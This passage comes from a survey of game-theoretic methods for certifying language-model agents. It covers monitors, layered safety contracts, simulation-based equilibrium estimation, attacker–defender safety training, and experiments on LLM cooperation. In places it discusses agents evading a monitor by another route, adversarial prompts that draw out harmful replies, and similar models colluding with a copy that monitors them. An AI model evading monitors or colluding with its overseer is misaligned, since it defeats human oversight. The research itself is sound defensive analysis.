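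Someone still has to make the agents comply, for example with a program that monitors their actions or blocks forbidden ones. Such a program can immediately stop an agent from writing to the file out of turn, but while the run continues, it cannot establish that an agent has broken a promise to reply "eventually". It also controls only the actions that pass through it, so an agent that can reach the file another way can evade it. An agent's goals matter again, because they determine whether it has a reason to look for another way.

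*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that one safety filter is not enough for a language-model agent, because the information needed to judge its actions arrives in stages. The paper proposes three layers of contracts. In its example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms without disturbing anyone's rest. The first layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot observes anything. The second checks whether the robot has permission to operate under current conditions, and blocks a visit to a restricted room. The third controls movement and force while the robot acts. Each layer's guarantee supplies the next layer's assumption.

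These guarantees are probabilistic. If the layers work with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, the chance that all three work is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If the probability for each layer is 0.98, the bound is 0.94. The bound holds however the failures are related. Bensalem and colleagues also give a version that adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, which they wrongly present as another lower bound. Suppose all three layers use the same language model and fail together 10% of the time, but never fail separately. The system is safe 90% of the time, but the formula gives 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.90 − 2 + 0.30 = 1. The simpler bound gives 0.70, which is a valid lower bound but may be too low to be useful.

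Bensalem and colleagues admit that nobody can derive the probabilities from theory, and that estimating them from an agent's logs is difficult because each step depends on the earlier ones. Each new model requires new estimates. Under a standard contract, even a slight violation of an assumption voids the guarantee. They would like guarantees to weaken gradually, but that would require a way to measure how much a plan's meaning differs from the intended one. No such measure exists yet for language models.

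The architecture covers only one agent, which is its most important gap when agents interact. The first layer checks that a request comes from an authorised person, but nothing checks messages from other agents, which can mislead an agent even if no single message is openly malicious. Bensalem and colleagues propose another layer that would trace each instruction back to a verified person. This could catch forged instructions, but not a conflict between two agents faithfully following their owners' orders.

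## Certificates obtained from simulation and training

Rational verification requires every agent's goal to be written as a logical formula. An analyst who lacks these formulas but can run the agents in a simulator can instead measure the payoffs they get when they play against one another. Researchers call this empirical game-theoretic analysis (EGTA) and have used it to study trading agents, advertising auctions, energy markets and programs that play StarCraft.

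### A payoff table built from runs

The analyst first lists a few candidate strategies for each agent. For a language-model agent, a candidate might be one model with a particular prompt and set of tools. A simulator plays every combination of candidates many times, and the analyst averages what each agent earned in each combination. These averages form a table, and ordinary game-solving software finds its equilibria. Madmon and Tennenholtz's game between 13 negotiating models has a table of this kind.

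Every average in the table is an estimate, and one bad estimate can create a false equilibrium or hide a real one. Areyan Viqueria, Cousins and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games*, work out how many runs make all the estimates accurate at once. Let K be the number of payoffs in the table, which is the number of agents times the number of strategy profiles. They use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent samples can stray from its expected value. With payoffs between 0 and 1, every estimate is within ε of the true payoff with probability at least 1 − δ if the simulator plays each profile

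m = ln(2K/δ) / (2ε²)

times. To estimate a single payoff with an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the analyst needs about 740 runs. A larger table gives chance more opportunities to mislead, so m grows with K, but only logarithmically. The total cost grows much faster, because every profile needs its own runs.

| Game | Profiles | Runs per profile | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, 2 strategies each | 4 | 1,150 | 4,600 |
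| Two agents, 10 strategies each | 100 | 1,800 | 180,000 |
| Five agents, 10 strategies each | 100,000 | 3,360 | 336 million |
| Five interchangeable agents, 10 strategies each | 2,002 | 2,510 | 5 million |

At one minute per run, 336 million runs would take a single computer more than 600 years. The last row shows how much symmetry helps. If an agent's payoff depends only on its own strategy and on how many others use each strategy, the analyst doesn't need to simulate the same mix of strategies again with the agents swapped.

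The runs must be independent of one another, but the agents' payoffs within a run can be correlated. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues give the example of a game where snow raises everyone's payoffs and rain lowers them. An earlier bound would exclude this game because it assumed independent payoffs.

Once every estimate is within ε, the 2ε bound from the section on partly known games applies in both directions. Every exact equilibrium of the simulated game is a 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated game, so a list of all the estimated game's 2ε-equilibria includes all of them. Every profile on that list is at worst a 4ε-equilibrium of the simulated game. With an error of 0.05, an agent could still gain 0.20 by deviating from some of the listed profiles. This is too coarse for the two-agent game from the first section, where confirming that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium requires errors of at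 most about 0.01, which takes about 28,800 runs per profile.

The list can also show that every equilibrium of the simulated game is safe, which follows if every 2ε-equilibrium of the estimated game is safe. This test is stricter than necessary, because a single unsafe approximate equilibrium can make a game fail even when all its exact equilibria are safe. There is no easy way to relax it. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues point out that the total payoff at the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily better or worse in the estimated game than in the simulated one, even when every individual payoff is accurate to within ε.

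The guarantee has two limits that more runs of the same profiles do not remove. First, it covers only deviations to strategies on the list. If an owner writes an eleventh prompt in the game with 10 strategies each, the analyst has to simulate 21 more profiles to add it to both lists. Second, the 95% confidence refers to the simulator's expected payoffs. If the simulated customers are more patient than real ones, the estimates can be within 0.05 of those payoffs and still be wrong about the payoffs in deployment.

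### Cutting the number of runs

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the noisiest possible payoffs, which jump between 0 and 1 from run to run. Most payoffs vary less. Cousins, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games*, use bounds that take the variance v into account. If the analyst knows v, the number of runs per profile is at most about

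2 ln(2K/δ) × (1/(3ε) + v/ε²).

Suppose payoffs in the five-agent game have a standard deviation of 0.1, so v is 0.01. About 360 runs per profile are then enough, compared with 3,360 under Hoeffding's bound. Usually the analyst has to estimate the variance from the same runs, which raises the number to about 1,860. The advantage over Hoeffding's bound grows as the target error shrinks. For payoffs with almost no noise, the number of runs is proportional to 1/ε instead of 1/ε², so halving the target error only doubles it.

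Cousins and colleagues also stop simulating a profile as soon as its own payoffs are accurate enough, so the analyst doesn't have to keep running every profile because a few are noisy. In tests on four random zero-sum games with 80 actions per player, this saved a great deal of simulation when most profiles had little noise and much less when most were close to the maximum. In the worst case, it requires slightly more simulation than the simple method.

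The data for a simulation can cost more than the simulator time. An analyst who studies an auction, for example, may have to pay for market research to learn what bidders think the goods are worth. The analyst can reuse each set of valuations for every profile, so the five-agent game needs 336 million runs but only 3,360 sets of valuations.

Another way to reduce the number of simulation runs is to stop simulating profiles that clearly aren't equilibria. Areyan Viqueria and colleagues simulate in growing batches and drop a profile once some agent could clearly gain by deviating from it. In random games with 324 or 1,024 payoffs, this gave a smaller error than dividing the same number of runs evenly among all profiles. In games with 8 or 24 payoffs, few profiles could be dropped, and dividing the runs evenly did slightly better.

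*Regret Pruning for Learning Equilibria in Simulation-Based Games* (Mishra, Cousins and Greenwald, 2022) gives a counterexample to the guarantee that a 2020 version of this pruning method was supposed to provide. The 2019 paper claims the same guarantee, and Cousins and Greenwald had worked on both.

In the counterexample, one agent chooses between two actions whose true payoffs are 2 and 1, the other agent has no choice, and the target error is 0.2. An early, rough estimate puts the worse action at 1.45. The algorithm stops simulating that action because its estimate is far below the better action's. Further runs then lower the estimate for the better action to 1.8. The worse action now appears to pay only 0.35 less, so playing it counts as a 0.4-equilibrium of the estimated game. Under the guarantee, it should be at worst a 0.8-equilibrium of the real game, but the agent could gain 1 by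 switching. Every estimate stayed within its stated error, so this isn't one of the rare failures that the confidence level allows.

The original rule still gives a guarantee for exact equilibria of the estimated game, but that game may have no exact equilibrium without randomisation. Mishra and colleagues repair the rule by dropping a profile only when its error is small compared with how unattractive it looks. One of their versions also covers equilibria in which agents randomise. Under that version, a γ-equilibrium of the estimated game is at worst a (2ε + 1.5γ)-equilibrium of the real one. In random zero-sum games with 40 actions per player and a very small target error, the repaired rules needed more than 50% fewer runs than the 2022 method of Cousins and colleagues to find equilibria without randomisation, and more than 40% fewer to find all equilibria.

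Very large tables may call for a bound based on Rademacher averages, which Areyan Viqueria and colleagues also use. These averages estimate the error from the data. The analyst gives each run a random plus or minus sign, averages the signed payoffs in every cell, and takes the largest result as a measure of how large a difference noise alone could produce. The resulting bound has no term for the size of the table, but its other terms are larger. At 95% confidence, it cannot be tighter than Hoeffding's until the table has about 13 billion payoffs, compared with 500,000 in the five-agent game.

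All these bounds are conservative. In tests on 400 small random games, Areyan Viqueria and colleagues shrank the reported error by more than a third, and the guarantee for equilibria without randomisation still held almost every time. An analyst who only wants a good guess could use far fewer runs, but the result would not be a certificate.

### Certifying a strategy without exploring the whole game

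EGTA keeps its tables small by treating a whole strategy as a single choice. But an agent that moves many times can deviate at any point, so it has an enormous number of possible strategies. Zhang and Sandholm (2020), in *Small Nash Equilibrium Certificates in Very Large Games*, work directly with the game tree, in which each node is a history of moves and each complete play ends in a payoff. They show how to bound a strategy's exploitability while leaving much of the tree unexplored.

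Suppose player 1 can stop and get a payoff of 0.6, or continue. If it continues, player 2 chooses left or right and wants to keep player 1's payoff low. Left gives player 1 a payoff of 0.4. Play after right could last millions more moves, and nobody has explored it, but player 1's payoff there must be between 0 and 1.

Continuing is worth 0 to player 1 if moving right leads to player 1's worst possible outcome, and 0.4 if it leads to the best, because player 2 will then go left. Player 1 should stop in either case. Stopping is therefore optimal whatever follows a move right, and the analyst can certify this without examining that part of the game.

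A certificate consists of the explored part of the game tree, a strategy for each agent, and lower and upper bounds on each agent's payoff in every unexplored branch. To check it, a computer calculates two payoffs for each agent. The first is the most the agent could get against the others' strategies if its payoff in every unexplored branch equalled the upper bound. The second is what the agent's own strategy would earn against them if its payoff in every unexplored branch equalled the lower bound. If the first exceeds the second by at most ε for every agent, the strategies form an ε-equilibrium of the full game, however the agents behave in the unexplored branches. The check takes time proportional to the size of the explored part.

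For two-player zero-sum games, Zhang and Sandholm also show how to find the best certificate that a given amount of exploration allows. The computer solves the explored tree twice, with every unexplored branch at player 1's lower bound and then with every one at its upper bound. Call the resulting values L and U. Player 1's strategy from the lower solution is pessimistic and guarantees it at least L. Player 2's strategy from the upper solution is also pessimistic, since player 1's gains are player 2's losses, and it holds player 1 to at most U. The true value V lies between them, so

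exploitability of player 1's strategy + exploitability of player 2's strategy ≤ (V − L) + (U − V) = U − L.

The same two solutions contain an optimistic strategy for each player, the one it would use if the unexplored branches were as good for it as possible. The algorithm explores every unexplored branch that play could reach if both players used these strategies, then solves the tree again. When no such branch is left, L equals U and the pessimistic strategies are an exact equilibrium. In the example, before the algorithm explores past "continue", L is 0.6 and U is 1. An optimistic player 1 would continue, so the algorithm explores there and finds the 0.4, which lowers U to 0.6.

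Zhang and Sandholm tested the algorithm on standard research games and computed exact equilibria in every case. In Goofspiel, players bid for a series of prizes and can use each bid only once. Leduc is a small form of poker, and their version let players raise without limit. The table gives the number of nodes in the smallest and largest versions of each game and the share that the algorithm explored.

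| Game | Smallest version | Share explored | Largest version | Share explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel, player 2 sees each bid first | 2,229 | 12.3% | 2,006,323 | 1.1% |
| Goofspiel, hidden bids | 2,229 | 27.5% | 2,006,323 | 13.3% |
| Goofspiel, hidden bids and random prize order | 1,066 | 29.0% | 8,530,656 | 21.7% |
| Leduc poker | 197,736 | 13.3% | 3,578,472 | 9.4% |

The share was smaller in larger games. The Leduc figures count only hands with up to 12 raises in a row, because the full game is infinite. The algorithm never needed to search beyond 12 raises, so it solved an infinite game exactly using a finite part of the tree.

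Some games have no small certificate. Zhang and Sandholm's example is matching pennies played over many rounds, where after each round player 2 learns what player 1 showed but player 1 learns nothing. Player 1 has to keep randomising to stay unpredictable, so almost every sequence of moves can occur, and a certificate with a small error has to cover nearly the whole game tree. Even when a small certificate exists, finding it can take time exponential in its size, because an algorithm that doesn't know where to look may explore the important branch last.

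The definition of a certificate also applies to games that are not zero-sum or have more than two players. Checking a certificate is still fast, but finding an equilibrium to certify is PPAD-hard. The certificate also guarantees less, because in these games it only limits what an agent could gain by deviating while everyone else keeps to the certified strategies.

For language-model agents, the hardest requirement to meet is probably the upper bound on payoffs in unexplored branches. Suppose two agents get 0.60 each by cooperating and can send any message. If nobody has explored what happens after some unusual message, we have to assume that its sender might get the maximum payoff of 1, so the certificate must allow for a gain of 0.40 from sending it. Simulating a few thousand likely messages does not lower that figure. Certification is much more realistic on a platform that restricts agents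 to a short menu of offers.

### When the simulator can only start from the beginning

The 2020 algorithm needs a simulator that can jump to any position, and its experiments assumed exact knowledge of the odds of every chance event. Most simulators only let a player start from the beginning and observe the results of play. *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2021) constructs certificates under this restriction.

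Each play adds the positions it passes through to the explored tree. At every chance event, the algorithm records how often each outcome has occurred and widens the payoff bounds to allow for sampling error. The widening is a multiple of the range of payoffs reachable from that event. In a two-player game with a single chance event that has two possible outcomes, the multiple is about 0.09 after 1,000 plays and 0.01 after 100,000. After t plays, all the bounds are correct with probability at least 1 − 2/t², so after 1,000 plays the chance that any bound is wrong is at most two in a million.

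The algorithm can use a low-regret learning rule at each stage instead of solving the game exactly, which makes larger games practical. After t plays, the bound on exploitability is proportional to √(log t / t), so halving it takes slightly more than four times as many plays. Zhang and Sandholm prove that no method can do better in general. Their proof uses a choice between a payoff of exactly 1/2 and a gamble whose odds are very close to even. Any method needs about as many samples as this rate implies to tell which is better with the required confidence.

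In experiments, the method gave useful bounds after fewer plays than the game had nodes. It also works for coarse correlated equilibria in games with several players and mixed interests. In both cases the analyst controls every player during learning, so the certificate applies to the learned strategies, which a rival company's agent may not play.

### A theorem about trained defenders

Attacker–defender training, a form of safety training for language models, is also a game. An attacker model writes prompts intended to draw harmful replies from a defender model, and a separate reward model, trained to judge replies, scores each one for safety. Training reinforces high scores for the defender and low scores for the attacker, so the game is zero-sum. Researchers proved in 2025 that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of this game responds safely.

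The proof relies on the defender always having a safe reply available, such as a refusal. If a safe reply scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0, a defender that refused everything would average 1. The defender must therefore also average 1 at equilibrium, or it could gain by switching to refusals. If some prompt drew harmful replies even occasionally, the attacker could gain by sending only that prompt, so the two would not be in equilibrium. At equilibrium, the defender's replies must therefore be safe even on prompts that the attacker never sends. This makes the theorem attractive, because training can sample only a tiny share of the possible prompts.

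*MAGIC* (2026) is part of a later dispute over whether the guarantee covers each response or only the average. The answer depends on how the reward model scores responses. If it gives harmful responses 0 and all others 1, an average of 1 means that no response is harmful, so the guarantee covers every response.

Suppose instead that a helpful, safe answer scores 1, a refusal 0.6 and a harmful answer 0. At equilibrium, the attacker sends requests for which a refusal is the best safe reply, and the defender averages 0.6. On any other prompt, the defender only has to average 0.6 to give the attacker no reason to switch. It could do this by answering helpfully 60% of the time and harmfully 40% of the time. The guarantee therefore covers only the average score and allows many harmful replies to prompts the attacker doesn't use.

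An approximate equilibrium weakens the guarantee even with scores of 1 and 0. At an ε-equilibrium, the defender averages at least 1 − ε overall, and no single prompt can lower that average by more than another ε. If ε is 0.05, a single prompt could still draw harmful replies 10% of the time. Someone who sent it 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

The theorem assumes that training reaches an equilibrium, which nobody has proved. As the section on learning explained, strategies in a zero-sum game can keep cycling while their averages converge, but developers normally deploy the latest model rather than a random choice among all its past versions. A high safety score at the end of training is weak evidence of equilibrium, since the attacker may have stopped finding new prompts. To measure how far the defender is from equilibrium, a developer would need an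 upper bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve, which for free text again raises the problem of unexplored branches.

The theorem also assumes that the reward model measures safety correctly. If it gives some kind of harmful reply a score of 1, the attacker gains nothing by seeking such replies out and the defender gains nothing by avoiding them, so the two can be in exact equilibrium while the defender does harm. High average accuracy does not solve this, because the 2ε bound depends on the largest error in the table. A reward model that scores 99% of replies correctly can still have an error of 1 on the rest.

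*MaMa* (2026) relies on testing against an adversary found by search. A successful attack in such a test is solid evidence of a weakness, whether or not the players have reached an equilibrium. If 1,000 independent attempts by one fixed adversary all fail, that adversary's success rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, but a better adversary might succeed much more often. The search therefore gives a lower bound on what attackers can gain, while a certificate needs an upper bound. A faulty reward model could hide successful attacks here too, although people can check its judgements by reading the transcripts of 1,000 attempts.

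## Experiments with language-model agents in games

Simulation shows how candidate strategies do against one another, but someone has to supply the candidates. Researchers can also give a language model a game with known equilibria and record what it chooses. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Cuhel, Za and Panos, 2026) analyses over 200,000 decisions that seven frontier models made in such games. One of its findings casts doubt on Nash equilibrium as a benchmark for agents that run on the same or similar models.

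### Copies that expect to agree

Language models sometimes appear to cooperate more when they learn that the other player is a copy of themselves. Cuhel and colleagues found that the models cooperated just as much with a stranger as with a copy if they expected the stranger's decisions to match their own.

Nash equilibrium excludes this expectation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the section on partly known games, mutual cooperation gives each agent 0.60 and mutual defection gives each 0.30, while a lone defector gets 0.80 and a lone cooperator 0.10. To check whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, an analyst changes one agent's action, keeps the other's fixed, and compares the 0.60 from cooperating with the 0.80 from defecting. But if both agents run on the same model with similar prompts, reasoning that leads one to defect will probably lead the other to defect too, which would give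 each of them 0.30 instead of 0.60.

Correlated equilibrium doesn't solve this, because it still assumes that one agent can disobey while the other follows its recommendation. An agent told to cooperate in this game would always gain 0.20 by defecting, so mutual defection is also the only correlated equilibrium.

Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should cooperate with a copy of itself or a similar agent. Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, so the theory recommends defecting even against an exact copy. Under evidential decision theory, what the choice indicates about the other agent also matters, so the theory recommends cooperating with a sufficiently similar one. To predict behaviour, an analyst needs to know which way the agents reason, but doesn't need to settle the dispute.

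Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define an equilibrium for agents that reason in the second way. Suppose two agents in a symmetric game both play s, and each believes that if it switched to s′, the other would switch too with probability b. They are in a b-similarity equilibrium if

u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s) for every alternative s′.

When b is 0, this is Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, both agents must play the best common strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that abandons mutual cooperation expects 0.30b + 0.80(1 − b), which is no more than the 0.60 it gets from cooperating when b is at least 0.4. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only equilibrium of this kind when b is above 0.4, and mutual defection is the only one when b is below 0.4. The analyst has to know b as well as the payoffs. In some games, no such equilibrium exists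 for intermediate values of b.

Kundu and colleagues tested nine models in a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 to a lone defector and 0 to a lone cooperator. With these payoffs, the threshold is 50%. In the prompt, they told each model to maximise its own points and stated how similar the other agent's decision-making was, from 0% to 100%. Each model answered ten times at each similarity level.

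When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt included a similarity score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but returned to full defection at higher scores. Each rate comes from only ten answers, so it is a rough estimate (the standard error of a 70% rate is about 15 points), but the difference between the six models and GPT-5.4 mini is far too large to be chance.

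Changes to the payoffs had roughly the predicted effects. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and the models' choices changed little. Adding 3 or 7 points to what each player gets when the other cooperates lowers the threshold to 20% or about 10%, respectively. With these payoffs, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 cooperated nearly every time once the score reached 10% to 30%. These results are encouraging, although Kundu and colleagues designed the concept partly to capture behaviour they had already seen in these experiments.

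Determining b for two real agents is harder, because the models relied on almost any score. When the prompt attributed the score to a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma identified it as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when the score was 100%. An opponent could exploit this by faking a high score and then defecting.

Honest measures of similarity can also differ. Kundu and colleagues measured how often pairs of models gave the same answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. With these rates as similarity scores, the models almost always defected and earned 1.02 points on average. When the models judged their similarity by reading each other's answers and reasoning on the same questions, they earned 1.62. To predict the outcome correctly, an analyst would have needed to know who measured the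 similarity and how, as well as the models and the payoffs.

These were mostly smaller models, chosen partly to limit costs, and the researchers set reasoning effort to low where they could. Larger models may be more inclined to cooperate with copies of themselves. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, in which more capable models held views more favourable to evidential decision theory. A stronger inclination to cooperate would help agents that are supposed to work together, but it could also help an agent collude with a copy that monitors it.

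### Where play meets equilibrium

Most of this research builds on *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared in 2023 and used models from the time of GPT-4. The models played two-player games in which each player had two actions, over a fixed number of rounds. They did well in games that reward self-interest, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but poorly in games that require coordination, such as Battle of the Sexes, where the players prefer different equilibria.

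*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) extended this work to 25 models from seven developers, 38 games and 826,990 decisions. The newest models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, date from early 2026. In competitive games, the models behaved similarly and played close to equilibrium. For example, they chose heads and tails about equally often in matching pennies, and they bid truthfully in Vickrey auctions, where truthful bidding is a dominant strategy because the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

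A mixed equilibrium requires unpredictable choices as well as the right odds. An agent that alternates between heads and tails uses each half the time but is completely predictable. *Playing games with Large language models* (2025), which tested older models, found that their choices were often very biased when they were prompted to play randomly. In matching pennies, an opponent that knows an agent shows heads 70% of the time can win 70% of rounds. Developers can avoid this problem by having the model state its probabilities and a program make the draw, since Kundu and colleagues' models could also answer with a mixed strategy.

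Cooperation varied much more between models than competitive play did. In Affonso's experiments, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the developer was a better predictor of a model's rate than size or reasoning ability. Researchers from King's College London and Oxford also found clear differences between developers' models in seven tournaments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints*.

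A typical game in Affonso's study was a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasted exactly ten rounds. Defection is best in round 10, because nobody can retaliate. If both players know that they will defect in round 10 whatever happens, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 9, and the same argument works back to round 1. This is backward induction, and it predicts defection in every round. The models behaved in at least three different ways:

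- GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round, roughly as backward induction predicts.
- Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round 1 and still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. People typically cooperate 10% to 20% of the time in the last round.
- Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 87% of the time in round 1 and more than 54% through round 9, then never in round 10.

Affonso notes that Gemini 3 Pro's pattern fits a different equilibrium, which David Kreps and colleagues described in the 1980s. If each player thinks there is a small chance that the other will reciprocate cooperation, even selfish players can gain by cooperating until near the end of the game. The same payoffs can therefore lead to quite different equilibrium behaviour, depending on the players' beliefs. An analyst can find an equilibrium that fits the agents' behaviour after seeing it, but would need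 to know their beliefs to predict it.

Cooperation rates can also change when developers release new versions. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for version 2.0 to 56.8% for version 3. By Affonso's figures, a company upgrading from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see defection rise from about 50% to 94%, so the old model's record would be a poor guide to the new one. Affonso's warning that the new model would defect 33 times more often is mistaken.

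The pattern was different in bargaining games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts the division or leaves both with nothing. Standard theory predicts a tiny offer, because a selfish responder accepts any positive amount. Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50%, compared with an average of about 40% for people, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. In the Nash demand game, both players name the share they want, and both get nothing if the demands exceed the total. Anthropic's models demanded 32% to 41%. Two agents that each demand 41% are not in equilibrium, because they leave 18% unclaimed and either could gain by demanding more. Affonso found that a model's cooperation rate was a poor predictor of how much it would demand.

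The prompt can also determine whether a model plays the equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), copies of Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed resource. In the two-agent version, an agent's share is its bid divided by the sum of both bids, and its payoff is twice its share minus its bid. In the single-round equilibrium, both agents bid 0.50 and earn 0.50. Agents told to maximise their payoff in the current round converged on this equilibrium.

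Another prompt explained that everyone would profit if they all bid less, and instructed the agents to bid low as a signal, match low bids and punish high ones. Bids fell, and the agents approached the highest total payoff. If both bid 0.10, each earns 0.90, although one of them could get about 1.20 for one round by raising its bid to 0.35. Yao and colleagues interpret such results as a tendency to cooperate, but here the prompt had supplied the cooperative strategy. When instructed only to maximise their total payoff over many rounds, agents changed their actions slowly, and the outcome depended on their random first moves.

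### The same game in different words

Few real decisions come with a payoff table, so *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models behave differently when a story describes the payoffs instead. It used GPT-5.1 to write and filter 1,535 high-stakes scenarios based on a catalogue of AI risks, each with the structure of one of six simple games. In one example, a Prisoner's Dilemma, two defence ministers must each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their development. Fifteen models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, played each scenario against copies of themselves.

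The models reached the outcome with the highest total payoff in 61% of cases. The rate was 77% in games of Chicken, where mutual defection is disastrous, and 47% in both Prisoner's Dilemmas and Battle of the Sexes scenarios. Given the Battle of the Sexes result, newer models still have the coordination problem Akata reported.

Several models appear in both this study and Affonso's. The table compares how often each model cooperated in Affonso's repeated games with how often two copies of it both cooperated in Cobben and colleagues' one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas.

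| Model | Affonso: repeated games | Cobben and colleagues: one-off stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69–72% | 98% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6% | 66% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 49% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 9% |

The ranking of the GPT-5 and Gemini models reverses. Self-interest can explain the Gemini results, since cooperating in a repeated game can win cooperation later, while a one-off game has no later rounds. It can't explain why the GPT-5 models usually defected in an abstract game but often cooperated in a story with the same structure. The GPT-5 models were probably responding to something in the story that the stated payoffs leave out, such as the harm an arms race would do.

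Cobben and colleagues tested this more directly by changing how they presented the scenarios. When they added numerical payoffs to the stories, equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points. The rate of socially best choices fell by 10.6 points, and by 15 to 30 points in the GPT-5 family. When they reduced the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas to payoffs alone, the models chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time on average. Equilibrium therefore predicts these models' choices well when the prompt looks like a game theory exercise, but predictions are least useful in that setting.

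Other details that leave the equilibria unchanged can also affect how models play. Listing the options in random order lowered success in Coordination games by 10.5 points, because some models had relied on the order to choose the same option. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that the language of the prompt sometimes affected cooperation as much as the choice of model did. It also found that incentives affected models' cooperation. Cuhel and colleagues gave different model families the same instruction to be rational, and some responded in opposite ways.

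A change meant to improve outcomes can make them worse if each agent responds to it separately. In Cobben and colleagues' games of Chicken, telling models about contracts raised the rate of mutual crashes from 6% to 38%, and letting them exchange messages raised it to 26%. Models often went straight when told that the other side would swerve, which is the best response to an opponent who swerves but causes a crash when both agents reason this way. Across all six games, the most effective change was adding a trusted mediator that privately recommended an action to each player. It raised the rate of socially best choices by 31 points, while equilibrium play fell slightly.

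### Other ways to predict choices

Behavioural economists have long known that people depart from equilibrium and have developed other models to predict what people will do. The table shows what these models predict for a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if the agent cares only about its own stated payoff. It also includes a classifier for comparison.

| Predictor | How it works | Prediction |
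|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Each agent responds optimally to what the others actually do | Always defects |
| Level-k reasoning | A level-0 agent follows a naive rule, and each higher level responds optimally to the level below | Always defects at level 1 or above |
| Quantal response | The agent makes costly mistakes less often than cheap ones | Defects more than half the time |
| Classifier trained on play | A program matches past choices to known strategies | Depends on the agent's record |

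Quantal response allows some cooperation. With λ = 7.6, the value from human experiments in the section on inferring payoffs, an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma above would cooperate 18% of the time. But quantal response can't predict a rate above 50%, because defection always has the higher payoff. Claude Opus 4.5 reached mutual cooperation in 98% of the one-off stories. If only the stated payoffs matter, neither mistakes nor any depth of reasoning above level 0 can explain this. The analyst has to change the payoffs, for example by adding a weight on the other agent's welfare, or assume that the model expects its copy to make the same choice.

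Scaling payoffs also tests quantal response. Multiplying every payoff by 10 doesn't change the Nash equilibria, but quantal response with a fixed λ predicts that an agent will make far fewer mistakes. The models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment barely changed their behaviour, but this is weak evidence against quantal response because most of them were already cooperating or defecting almost every time. Games in which a model's choices vary would be a better test.

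**Level-k reasoning.** Researchers often measure depth of reasoning with the beauty contest, in which players choose a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If level-0 players choose 50 on average, a level-1 player expects this and chooses 33, a level-2 player expects 33 and chooses 22, and higher levels move towards the equilibrium at 0. People's first guesses average about 37. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) cites a study in which more capable models guessed about 18, between levels 2 and 3.

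Teo tested Qwen 2.5, an old family of open models, under 360 combinations of model size (0.5 to 32 billion parameters), sampling temperature (the amount of randomness in the output), numerical precision, instruction training and prompt wording. Teo concludes that each model has a fixed level of reasoning that depends on its size, and that it recalls this level from training rather than working it out during the game.

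Some of the evidence comes from a public goods game. Four players each have 20 tokens per round, and every token a player contributes returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The player therefore loses 0.6 tokens for each one contributed, so the equilibrium is to contribute nothing. People usually contribute about half at first and less as the game continues. The models' contributions stayed flat or rose, and they didn't fall in the last round even when the prompt identified it as the last.

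Level-k reasoning doesn't explain these contributions well, since every player above level 0 should give nothing. The claim that models ignore the last round doesn't hold for newer ones either, since Gemini 3 Pro suddenly switched to defection in round 10. Teo compares the models with people, so the experiment tests how human-like the models' choices are, not whether a model's level in one game helps predict what it will do in another.

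Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, offers a theory of the difference between people and language models:

human choice = classical prediction + δ

language-model choice = classical prediction

Here δ is the systematic effect of people's limited ability to compute. According to the theory, a language model retrieves the textbook answer in well-known games, so its δ should be about zero. The paper proposes tests of this idea, such as rewording a game or checking whether choices depend on earlier rounds, but does not measure how well the idea predicts new behaviour.

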